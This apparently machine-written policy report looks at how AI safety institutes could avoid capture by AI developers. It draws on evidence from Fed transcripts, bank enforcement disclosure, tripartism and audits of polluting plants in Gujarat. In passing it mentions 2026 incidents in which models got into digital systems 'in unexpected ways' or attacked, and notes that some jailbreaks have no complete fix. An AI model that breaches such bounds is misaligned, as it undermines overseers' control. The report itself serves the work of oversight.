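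The general rules for public servants already apply to staff at both institutes. In the United States, officials may not work on matters that affect their own finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. They should normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Former officials may never represent someone else to the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. None of these rules limits how long one person may test one company's models.

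The SEC's experience shows the value of disclosing staff moves. Former staff must notify the agency when they intend to represent a client before it. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 such notices in five years, some filed within days of the person's departure, according to Chicago Booth. Requiring departing AI testers to file a similar notice listing the models they had tested would place almost no burden on recruits. It would also give researchers the records they need to find out whether testers treat their future employers differently.

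## Publication, at once or after a delay

A register of departing testers would show who had tested which models, but it is harder to decide how much of the testing to publish, and when. Evaluators who know that outsiders will read their work have a reason to prepare carefully and to report flaws that a company would prefer to ignore. But they may also hesitate to raise tentative doubts, and a detailed report on an unfixed flaw can help an attacker. Publishing after a delay might preserve much of the incentive for careful work while reducing these drawbacks. Economists have studied both delayed and immediate publication, though not in AI testing.

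### Transcripts after five years

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets US interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee. Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts after five years and soon extended the policy to future meetings.

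Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that the public would read it. The official votes reveal little about disagreement, because members usually voted with the chairman even if they had argued against him. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of this kind and found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. An earlier version of the paper found the same for disagreement over the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

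Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents in Meade's data. They compared 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with 32 from 1994 to 1997:

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken disagreement with the chairman | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken disagreement by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Votes against the chairman | 35 | 13 |
| Votes against the chairman by governors | 16 | 2 |

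Swank and colleagues doubt that easier decisions caused the drop, because the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. They suspect that the governors had begun to settle their differences elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described a board meeting the day before the FOMC met, where governors exchanged views much more freely. The regional presidents did not attend. Meyer's account is only suggestive, because he joined after the change and could not say how much the governors had talked beforehand in earlier years. Meade also had to correct one of her tables, which had overstated how often members disagreed, but she reported that her main conclusions still held.

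### More preparation and more conformity

Counting dissents can detect guarded discussion but not better preparation. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both in the transcripts. They used an algorithm to group words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade, and to estimate how much of each speech belongs to each group. They also counted words, questions, statements and numbers. They treated the two main parts of a meeting separately, since members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance but have to react to the chairman when they discuss interest rate decisions.

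After 1993, members used about 30 per cent more words in the discussion of interest rates, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They also cited 45 per cent more numbers. The meetings had become more scripted. But these differences could reflect changes in the economy, or the Fed's decision to start lightly editing the transcripts.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more reason to care about their reputation, because outsiders know less about their ability. If publication changed behaviour through reputation, it should have changed newcomers most, while an economic shock or a new editing policy would affect everyone at the meeting. Each result below is the change in the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

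| Part of the meeting | Change among newcomers, relative to veterans |
|---|---|
| The economy | 48 per cent more numbers, and a wider range of topics |
| Interest rates | 34 per cent fewer statements, 52 per cent fewer questions, and a 3.5 per cent higher estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more but debated less. To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues adapted the idea of ranking web pages by their links. They counted a member as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers gained influence over the committee and Greenspan after 1993. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation at least offset the harm from conformity.

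That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A colleague who takes up a topic may have learned something or may just be following the agenda, and nobody measured whether the committee set better interest rates. The finding on disagreement is also fragile, because Hansen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissent. The evidence for more preparation and less back-and-forth is stronger. A test on an invented policy change in October 1990 showed no similar pattern, so the newcomers were probably not already changing in this way.

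Many AI testers are early in their careers and may hope to work for a developer, so publication could affect them at least as strongly as it affected newcomers at the Fed. But an institute can publish a test result without naming anyone who doubted it in a meeting.

### How the Bank of England divided its record

Something similar happened at the Bank of England in 2014, when Parliament learned that the Bank taped its rate-setting committee's meetings and deleted the tapes once the minutes were out. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, for advice. Warsh listened to recordings of the two-day meetings and reported in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014) that members tested ideas and interrupted one another on the first day, then each explained a decision they had largely reached on the second.

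Warsh recommended a different rule for each kind of record:

- The Bank should publish its decision, the reasons and each member's vote as soon as possible.
- The minutes should give a fuller account of the first day's arguments without transcribing them.
- Transcripts of the second day, with the main staff papers, should follow after five to ten years.
- Nobody should record the first day at all.

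The Bank of England chose a lag of eight years, starting with the meeting of March 2015, according to the London School of Economics. Nobody has shown that eight years works better than five. City AM's *Why the Bank of England must stop deleting its historical records* reported that in 2014 the Bank of Japan waited ten years and the European Central Bank planned to wait 30. Warsh found no precise way to choose a lag and suggested looking at the length of business cycles and of members' terms. The Fed's experience suggests that a five-year wait is short enough to change how people behave.

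### Bank enforcement orders after 1989

Most of what bank supervisors do is still secret, but since 1989 they have had to publish their formal orders against banks. Congress required this after many savings and loan associations failed. The FDIC had proposed publishing the orders in 1985, but the proposal stalled. Of the 768 letters the agency received, 57 supported the idea. Banks feared that depositors would panic.

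Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that after the change regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. The economists identified earlier, secret orders from the notices that regulators had to publish when they ended an old order after 1989. These notices revealed the bank's name and the date of the original order.

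Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a page of research summaries, gives figures from a 2020 version of the study. Before the change, a bank with more bad loans than three-quarters of banks was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with fewer than three-quarters of them. Afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. In counties with more newspapers per person, regulators became 40 per cent more likely to issue an order and acted 31 per cent faster. The comparison between counties is the best reason to think that publicity changed the regulators' behaviour.

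The orders grew 46 per cent longer, used more standard phrases, and required another five and a half years of education to understand. A regulator worried about its reputation has reason to act, but also to write defensively.

Publicity also affected the banks. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that deposits at banks under an order fell by 3.2 to 7 per cent compared with the period of secrecy. The banks improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but Chicago Booth's summary reports that they were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail and failed almost nine months sooner. Faster failure may be harmful, if depositors ran from banks that could have recovered, or beneficial, if banks that would have failed anyway stopped losing money earlier.

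The method misses orders that regulators issued and ended before 1989, so enforcement in the secret era looks rarer than it was. Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by studying only the last four years before the change, since most orders last two to four years. The savings and loan crisis might also explain tougher supervision, but they report that their results held when they checked for it.

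### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The cleanest comparison comes from Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), which studies the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces American workplace-safety law. Under a policy that began in 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000, and sent it to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets the publicity, so Johnson used the cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the fine.

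After an OSHA press release about one workplace, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and their workers had fewer injuries. ProSales' *Study*, a report in the building-supplies trade press, puts the improvement at 73 per cent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The evidence suggests employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

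A public finding about one developer's model might similarly push other developers to check their own. But a factory manager who reads an OSHA release learns which rule a neighbour broke and knows that an inspector could fine the factory too. An AI safety institute has no rules to enforce and cannot issue fines. Its reports would have to influence developers through pressure from customers, employees and competitors, and nobody has measured whether that happens.

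### The argument over stress tests

In a stress test, a bank supervisor estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Supporters of publishing the results argue that it lets depositors and investors avoid weak banks and lets the public judge whether the supervisor is hiding problems. Kleymenova and Tomy summarise several economists' objections to disclosure by bank regulators, and these objections also apply to stress tests.

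Disclosure can destroy insurance. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose $10 billion, but not which one. All ten would gain from agreeing to pay $1 billion each. If a stress test identifies the losing bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to agree. Publication may also start a run on a weak bank that could have survived. Banks may cooperate less with an examiner whose findings can hurt them. A regulator that expects investors to do some of the monitoring may also gather less private information itself. The greater reliance on public signals after 1989 is consistent with that, though it could also mean that regulators wanted their decisions to be easy to defend.

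The strongest argument for secrecy in banking is the danger of a bank run, and it mostly doesn't apply to AI. A model doesn't become less safe because customers learn about a flaw and leave. It may become less safe if the report tells attackers how to exploit the flaw, but that is a reason to withhold the method, not the existence or severity of the problem. The worry that publication will discourage cooperation applies more strongly to AI, because developers, unlike banks, don't have to admit examiners. Publication might also lead an institute to favour tests that outsiders find easy to understand over slower work on unfamiliar risks.

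### What the two institutes publish

Neither institute publishes a complete record, and their habits differ:

| Information | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of agreements | Britain has published three memoranda in full | Summaries only, and the May 2026 announcement has disappeared from NIST's website |
| Models tested | No complete list, but individual reports name models | No complete list, but a total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
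| Results for American models | Several reports since 2024, some unfavourable | Joint reports with UK AISI in 2024; scores for comparison in reports on Chinese models |
| Results for Chinese models | A joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 | Reports on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
| Disagreements with the developer | No regular practice, though UK AISI and Anthropic have publicly differed on why newer models attacked less often | None known |

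Judging by NIST's news list, CAISI has published full evaluations of Chinese models but few, if any, of American ones since it took that name in June 2025. Under its old name, it and UK AISI published joint pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

The reports on Chinese models may all be accurate, but they use American models mainly as the standard that the Chinese models fail to reach. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a later report, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a 2026 report with a similar message.

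The imbalance has innocent explanations. The Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no confidences to keep. A detailed report on an unreleased American model could expose a flaw or a trade secret. American developers already publish system cards, while Chinese companies may reveal less about safety. The administration had also asked for evaluations of Chinese models, and in June 2026 it reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing.

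These reasons explain much, but not all, of the imbalance. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it has still published critical reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI could buy access to a released American model, or download an American open-weight model, and report on it without using confidential information from a company. If it did so regularly, the innocent explanation would look much stronger.

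Some information, such as the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", can be published at once because it concerns no particular model and reveals no weakness in anyone's software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish these criteria. It also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

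### A possible schedule

Suppose a developer gives an institute a model on 1 March and launches it on 1 April. The testers find 12 flaws. By launch the developer has fixed eight, left three open and disputed one. With invented dates and numbers, a schedule could look like this:

| Date | What the institute publishes | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A numbered entry in a public register, without the model's name | None |
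| 1 April | The name, the version tested, the days of access, and a summary of the 12 flaws with the developer's reply on the disputed one | Johnson on publicity, and Kleymenova and Tomy on supervisors |
| After each fix, or by 1 October | Technical detail on how the testers found the flaw | No study, though Anthropic and OpenAI published some details of repaired flaws in 2025 |
| 1 March five years later | Test plans, full results, draft reports and correspondence with the developer | The FOMC studies, with mixed results |

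The register would omit the name at first because competitors could infer from news of a test that a launch is near. It would mainly let outsiders count the evaluations that never led to a report. If the developer never launched the model, the institute could add the name after a year.

Publishing a summary at launch has the best support, because both studies found that prompt publicity changed behaviour, though neither involved an overseer that the firm could send away. The longer, more formulaic bank orders also suggest that officials may hide findings in standard phrases. A fixed two-page form, with the number of open flaws at the top, would leave them less room to do so. Printing the developer's reply would let readers see a disagreement without having to assume that either side was right.

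Technical details are the most dangerous part to publish. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar deadline would stop AI developers from keeping a flaw secret by never fixing it. But some jailbreaks have no complete fix, and information that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous for decades. Officials would need the power to withhold such details after the deadline, and they could abuse it. They could at least publish how many details they withheld and the reason for each.

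The full file matters most for detecting capture because it would contain the records that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The Fed's delay is five years, but the case for waiting that long in AI is weak because most models are out of date much sooner. Three years might be safe for most of a file, though a longer delay would better protect staff who are still looking for jobs in the industry.

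The file should probably leave out recordings of the testers' debates. Hansen and colleagues found the most guarded behaviour in spontaneous discussion, and Warsh wanted to keep the equivalent part of the Bank's meetings off the record. But if Swank and colleagues are right, people will move sensitive conversations out of any record they expect to become public. A company that wants a softer report could phone instead of writing. The institute could log the date, participants and subject of each call, but no study shows whether such a log would deter anyone.

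A fixed schedule might also reduce the fear of losing access, because a developer would decide only once, before signing, whether it can accept the rules. Some developers might then refuse to sign. The banks that opposed publication in 1985 could not refuse when Congress later required it. The developers named in UK AISI's incident report did not leave, but one frank report demands less of them than a permanent duty to publish.

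The schedule would also have to bind officials even when it became inconvenient. Bank regulators cannot suspend their schedule because Congress made publication a legal duty, whereas CAISI published at its own discretion.

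## Third parties at the table and auditors hired by the companies

Outsiders learn from a published test result what officials and a developer have already settled between themselves. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed letting an outsider take part in the bargaining, an idea they called tripartism. They set it out in *Tripartism* (1991) and expanded it in a book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

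American AI policy has made more progress on external auditors than on including public interest groups in negotiations. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire such auditors. An auditor answers to a client who may replace it, whereas a public interest group answers to its members, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### Why cooperation invites capture

Ayres and Braithwaite begin with a game the political scientist John Scholz devised about a factory's sulphur pollution. The firm can serve the purpose of the rules or evade them. The regulator can overlook technical breaches by a firm that is cutting pollution, or enforce every rule to the letter. Each cell below gives the sulphur the firm removes in a year and what the rules cost the firm.

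| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single round, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gets another 25 tons removed by being strict. But if neither cooperates, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when cooperating would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

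They can escape this trap if they expect to meet again. Each can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, a strategy known as tit for tat. It works only if both care enough about future rounds, which depends partly on how likely they think another round is. Frequent model releases favour cooperation in AI testing because a developer that misleads the testers in March will probably face them again in June. Cooperation is harder to sustain because either side is free to leave the agreement.

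Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators. An agency was less likely to prosecute if it oversaw few companies, if they all belonged to one industry, if its inspectors regularly saw the same companies, and if many of its inspectors had worked in the industry. AI safety institutes seem to have all four features.

The same features also help corruption. Two people who deal with each other for years can learn whether the other keeps a bargain, and can keep exchanging favours. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that corrupt police officers are more likely to be found in illegal gambling squads than in burglary squads, because gambling squads keep meeting the same people. The usual remedies are to rotate staff, limit officials' discretion, or give one agency many industries to oversee, but all of these weaken the relationship that makes cooperation possible. Ayres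 and Braithwaite wanted a remedy that would preserve it.

### A little sympathy and too much

They treat capture as a change in what the regulator wants. An uncaptured regulator counts only the public's result. A captured one also counts the firm's, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

regulator's payoff = α × firm's result + (1 − α) × public's result

Suppose, for illustration, that the firm and the public each get 8 when both cooperate and 5 when neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 10.

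With α at 0, a regulator facing an honest firm is tempted to turn strict, because strictness is worth 10 to it and leniency only 8. The firm would then have spent money on a better way of cutting pollution, and the regulator would still demand the equipment in the rulebook. At α = 0.3, strictness towards an honest firm is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is less than 8, so the regulator is no longer tempted. Leniency towards a cheat is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than the 5 from punishing it, so the regulator still punishes cheats. At α = 0.6, leniency towards a cheat is worth 6, so the regulator lets the cheating go on.

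Ayres and Braithwaite therefore separate three forms of capture by where the two sides start and where they end up:

- *Inefficient capture* turns cooperation into tolerated cheating. In the example, the combined result falls from 16 to 10.
- *Zero-sum capture* turns mutual hostility into tolerated cheating. The combined result stays at 10, but the firm gains 5 and the public loses 5. With other numbers the total could rise or fall.
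- *Efficient capture* turns mutual hostility into cooperation. The combined result rises from 10 to 16, and both sides gain.

The third form would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public is better off, but it applies to AI testing. When OpenAI cooperated over the security holes in ChatGPT Agent, CAISI could still have won attention by denouncing the company. A tester with some sympathy for the engineers would not do that, and OpenAI would be more willing to share its next prototype. That sympathy becomes harmful if the tester also keeps quiet about a flaw the company refuses to fix.

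A firm can't always get the good form of capture without the bad one. In the example, efficient capture needs α above 0.2 and tolerated cheating needs α above 0.5, so a regulator with α between those values allows only the first. But if the four outcomes are evenly spaced, as they are in Scholz's table, both thresholds are one third, and a regulator sympathetic enough to stop harassing honest firms would also be sympathetic enough to excuse dishonest ones.

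### What the third player changes

Under tripartism, a public interest group has the right to see everything the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite mostly discuss a version in which one group holds these rights and others compete to replace it.

A firm that wants to cheat safely must now win over everyone who could act against it. Suppose lobbying one body until it tolerates cheating costs 2 on the scale above. A firm on hostile terms with its regulator gains 5 if its cheating goes unpunished, so if it has to lobby only the regulator, it makes a profit of 3. With one outside group also at the table, the cost doubles to 4 and the profit falls to 1. With two groups, the cost is 6 and the firm loses 1. Some campaigners will also refuse however much the firm lobbies them, and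 then its lobbying of the others is wasted.

The group can help an honest regulator too. An official who wants to punish a breach without ruining a good working relationship can truthfully tell the firm that the group will act if the agency doesn't. A group may also be better placed to check that a firm has kept its agreements. A nursing home inspector, for example, may come once a year to ask whether the food arrives hot, but the residents eat it every day.

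But a third player also makes efficient capture harder to sustain, since any group with the right to sue can take a cooperating firm to court. Ayres and Braithwaite hope to prevent this through a shared culture in which people think badly of anyone who lets a cheat go, and equally badly of anyone who hounds a firm that is keeping its word. That may be realistic among people who meet regularly, but it is a hope they add to their model, not a result of the model's incentives.

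### Captured, extreme or timid groups

A firm can capture the group that watches officials as well as the officials themselves, and a fourth body added to watch that group could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the group's role must be contestable, meaning that rivals could take it over. They borrow the idea from economics, where a firm without competitors may still keep its prices low for fear of attracting one. If a group's leaders side with the firm, members can vote them out, another group can claim the seat, or disappointed members can start a new group.

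Braithwaite had some experience of this as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote Australian product standards. Its requests to see the drafts and minutes of some others warned those committees that it might still join. The political scientist Ross Cheit doubted that such warnings are enough, and thought that what matters is who actually takes part. The economic analogy isn't reassuring either, since Ayres and Braithwaite concede in a note that few modern markets are contestable, and that several studies of American airlines, once a favourite example, had rejected the idea.

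Contestability also depends on information, because rivals can accuse a group of selling out only if they can find out what it agreed to. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want every member of every competing group to be able to see the regulator's deals. They do not expect many people to read them, and they accept long periods of apathy as long as a few people would notice a bad deal and protest.

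Companies are more likely to worry that the group will be extreme. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion helps make groups extreme. Suppose a group has no facts about a firm and thinks it is honest with probability q. On the scale above, attacking the firm is worth 10q + 5(1 − q) to the group and holding back is worth only 8q, so attacking is better however likely the firm is to be honest. A group that has the facts, and expects to be at the table next year, can learn to save its attacks for cheats. The leaders of an excluded group also have nothing to show their members except public battles.

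That reply works better for groups that want results than for groups that want to stop a particular technology. Some AI campaigners would regard any successful cooperation with a developer as a failure. Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the choice of group to democratic politics. Parties could name in their manifestos the organisations they would admit, or citizens could receive vouchers to assign to the organisations they trust. Either way, a government would have to accept critics it did not choose, which neither Washington nor London has done in AI testing.

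*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take interest groups' subtle influence seriously enough, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the public better. The criticism is fair to the extent that it applies to their model, which reduces influence to a price. People also defer to a company because they admire it or dislike conflict, as Kwak observed in finance. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this but think a third-party group still helps, because an official who gives in to the company to avoid a quarrel will then have one with the group.

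### Evidence from workplaces and insurance

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for giving third parties a seat at the table "purely theoretical", and the early evidence they could find was mixed. Scholz compared how well workplace inspection prevented injuries in 34 American states. States that were lenient with cooperative firms and strict with bad ones did better, but enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, but bad enforcement may itself cause complaints, and filing a complaint gives workers a much smaller role than a seat at the table would.

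Joseph Rees studied an American programme that came closer to giving workers a seat at the table. Committees of workers and managers took over much of the safety inspection. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of injuries that led to lost working time. The committees could deal with any hazard, and usually agreed on a remedy without consulting the rules. When they disagreed, managers sometimes imposed their reading of the rules without giving reasons, and workers deferred to them. Australian research also found worker representatives reluctant to confront employers. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weak groups were a bigger problem than extreme ones.

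Alison Morantz (2013) provides better numbers in a later study of American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She found that unionised mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. They also reported more injuries overall, probably because workers there reported minor ones more fully, so Morantz relied on deaths and traumatic injuries, which are hard to hide. Mines do not become unionised at random, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between them. American law also allows miners without a union to choose a representative to accompany inspectors, so the gap suggests that having an organisation behind the representative matters as well as having the right.

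David Weil (1991) found that unionised factories were more likely to receive a safety inspection, that inspectors examined them more closely, and that their employers paid higher penalties. Tripartism predicts this effect, since the union pushes the regulator to act. The finding does not prove that the extra enforcement was worth its cost.

Unions are unusually strong third parties because they have paying members who work at the site and can be hurt there. Insurance consumers are more like AI users, since both groups are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of how the product works. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz examined programmes that help consumer representatives take part in American insurance regulation, including one run by the state regulators' national association. He concluded that such programmes can limit the industry's influence if governments design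 them well. His conclusion rests on case studies, which are much weaker evidence than Morantz's, and nobody has measured comparable effects in AI.

### Who could take the seat in AI testing

An AI safety institute could offer a third party the first two of the three rights, information and a seat at the table. It has no equivalent of the third, because the agreements create no duty enforceable in court. The nearest substitute would be a right to publish a dissent. Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing information, and it affects each candidate third party differently.

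| Candidate | What it would bring | How secrecy limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Academics with security clearance | Technical skill, and access to classified tests | The government grants the clearance and can withdraw it. They could not explain a dissent in public |
| Non-profit evaluators | Experience of testing frontier models | Most of their access depends on developers' consent and confidentiality terms |
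| Trade unions | Members who can replace their leaders, and knowledge of how AI affects work | They could tell members little about hacking or weapons tests |
| Parliamentary committees | An elected mandate and the power to question ministers | Ordinary committees cannot read classified files, and members see few details of any one test |

Cleared academics could follow the work most easily, but they fit Ayres and Braithwaite's theory worst. They have no members who could remove them, and rivals could not tell whether they had done the job well. An official who disliked their views could also find a reason not to renew their clearances. That risk would be greater at CAISI than at UK AISI, given what happened to Collin Burns.

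Non-profit evaluators are the most practical choice. UK AISI has already promised to give METR its transcripts from the July 2026 incident, which comes close to the first right, though the institute chose both the reviewer and the material. Like the institutes, evaluators need access to developers' next models, so they face the same temptation to stay silent. A non-profit that a developer pays for other work would have a further reason to avoid criticizing that developer.

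Unions have the best record in other industries, but mostly on hazards that their own members face. They would be well suited to tests of AI in hospitals or warehouses, and less so to tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. A union of developers' own research staff would know far more, but many of them hold shares in the company.

Britain already combines secrecy with elected oversight through its Intelligence and Security Committee, which reads secret material about the intelligence agencies and publishes reports from which the government can remove sensitive passages. A similar committee for AI testing could ask how many serious findings remain unresolved and whether a company had edited a report. But it would see agreements only after the institute and the company had made them, and its members, as busy politicians, would probably not notice a badly designed test.

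Splitting the third-party seat between two groups would avoid some of these problems. An openly chosen group could help settle the terms of testing, as the committees in negotiated rulemaking did, and could see the number and severity of unresolved findings. A few cleared evaluators could see the technical files and tell the first group whether its summary was honest. Misleading the public would then take two people instead of one. The arrangement would still rely on the evaluators' word, and a developer could refuse to sign an agreement that included it.

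The US government has not moved in this direction. Publishing its review framework, as ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged in September, would not give outsiders a place in the negotiations or access to the results of any review.

### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the six companies.

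The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and each form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord leaves open turning the steps into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

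In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered. This view is reasonable if the alternative is a slow or badly written law. Board committees can also matter, because directors may be liable if they ignore a written warning. But the accord gives neither the public nor an AI safety institute a role in the process.

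A government task force now follows up on the promises. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. After the task force met the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee hold a first review.

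Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models do not get into digital systems "in unexpected ways", the kind of failure that UK AISI and several developers saw that summer. Each company will also write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak one.

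Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments covers publication, who may serve as an auditor, or what happens if a company dismisses one. The companies could still settle these points well. If they follow the usual practice in other industries, each will choose and pay its own auditor.

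### Auditors in Gujarat

The best test of that practice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to find out whether different terms would make auditors more honest.

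Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

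The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers left about half under the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. They had independent engineers return unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
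4. In the second year they paid accurate auditors more and inaccurate ones less.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the standard when the true share was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent.

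The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among readings. Plants with the highest readings improved most, probably because Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for the worst offenders.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully about the plants that the researchers had assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. This is the most useful result for AI because it shows that the terms of the job corrupted the reports, so hiring only reputable auditors would not be enough.

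The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They also checked only some of the plants under the old system, and did not pick all of those at random. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results, since the honest work cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant and their pay rose by about 21,000 on average.

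### From pollution readings to AI models

As far as anyone has published its terms, the accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | The accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Each company hires its own |
| Payment from a central fund | No published rule, so the company presumably pays |
| Surprise repeat of a fifth of the readings | None announced |
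| Higher pay for accuracy | None announced |

Defenders of hired auditors can point out that audit firms in Gujarat competed on price in an obscure market, while an evaluator of frontier models would suffer badly if a model it had approved caused a disaster. A developer may also speak more freely to an auditor it trusts, and would reasonably object if a lottery sent its unreleased model to a firm that also works for a rival.

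Concern for reputation gives only limited protection against bias. Credit rating agencies are well known and depend on investors' trust, but Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency stood to gain more business. An auditor of frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so losing one would hurt it badly.

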